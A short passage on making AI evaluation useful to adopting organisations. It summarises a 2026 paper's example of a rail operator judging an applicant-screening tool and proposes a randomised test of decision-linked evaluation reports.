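Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give similar advice to organisations that adopt AI. They describe a rail operator considering an AI tool for screening job applicants. Its managers want to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates more work, and who benefits. The operator would turn these concerns into things it can observe and link them to a decision, such as whether to start a pilot. This could also help a developer, because it is harder to dismiss a customer who can say which result would end the contract than one who is vaguely dissatisfied.

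This advice is sensible but has not been validated experimentally, which Gekker and colleagues say would be valuable future work. Evaluators could start by randomly choosing half of the reports they already plan to send and adding the decision each result should inform and the score that should trigger action. They could then compare how many faults developers repair in each half.
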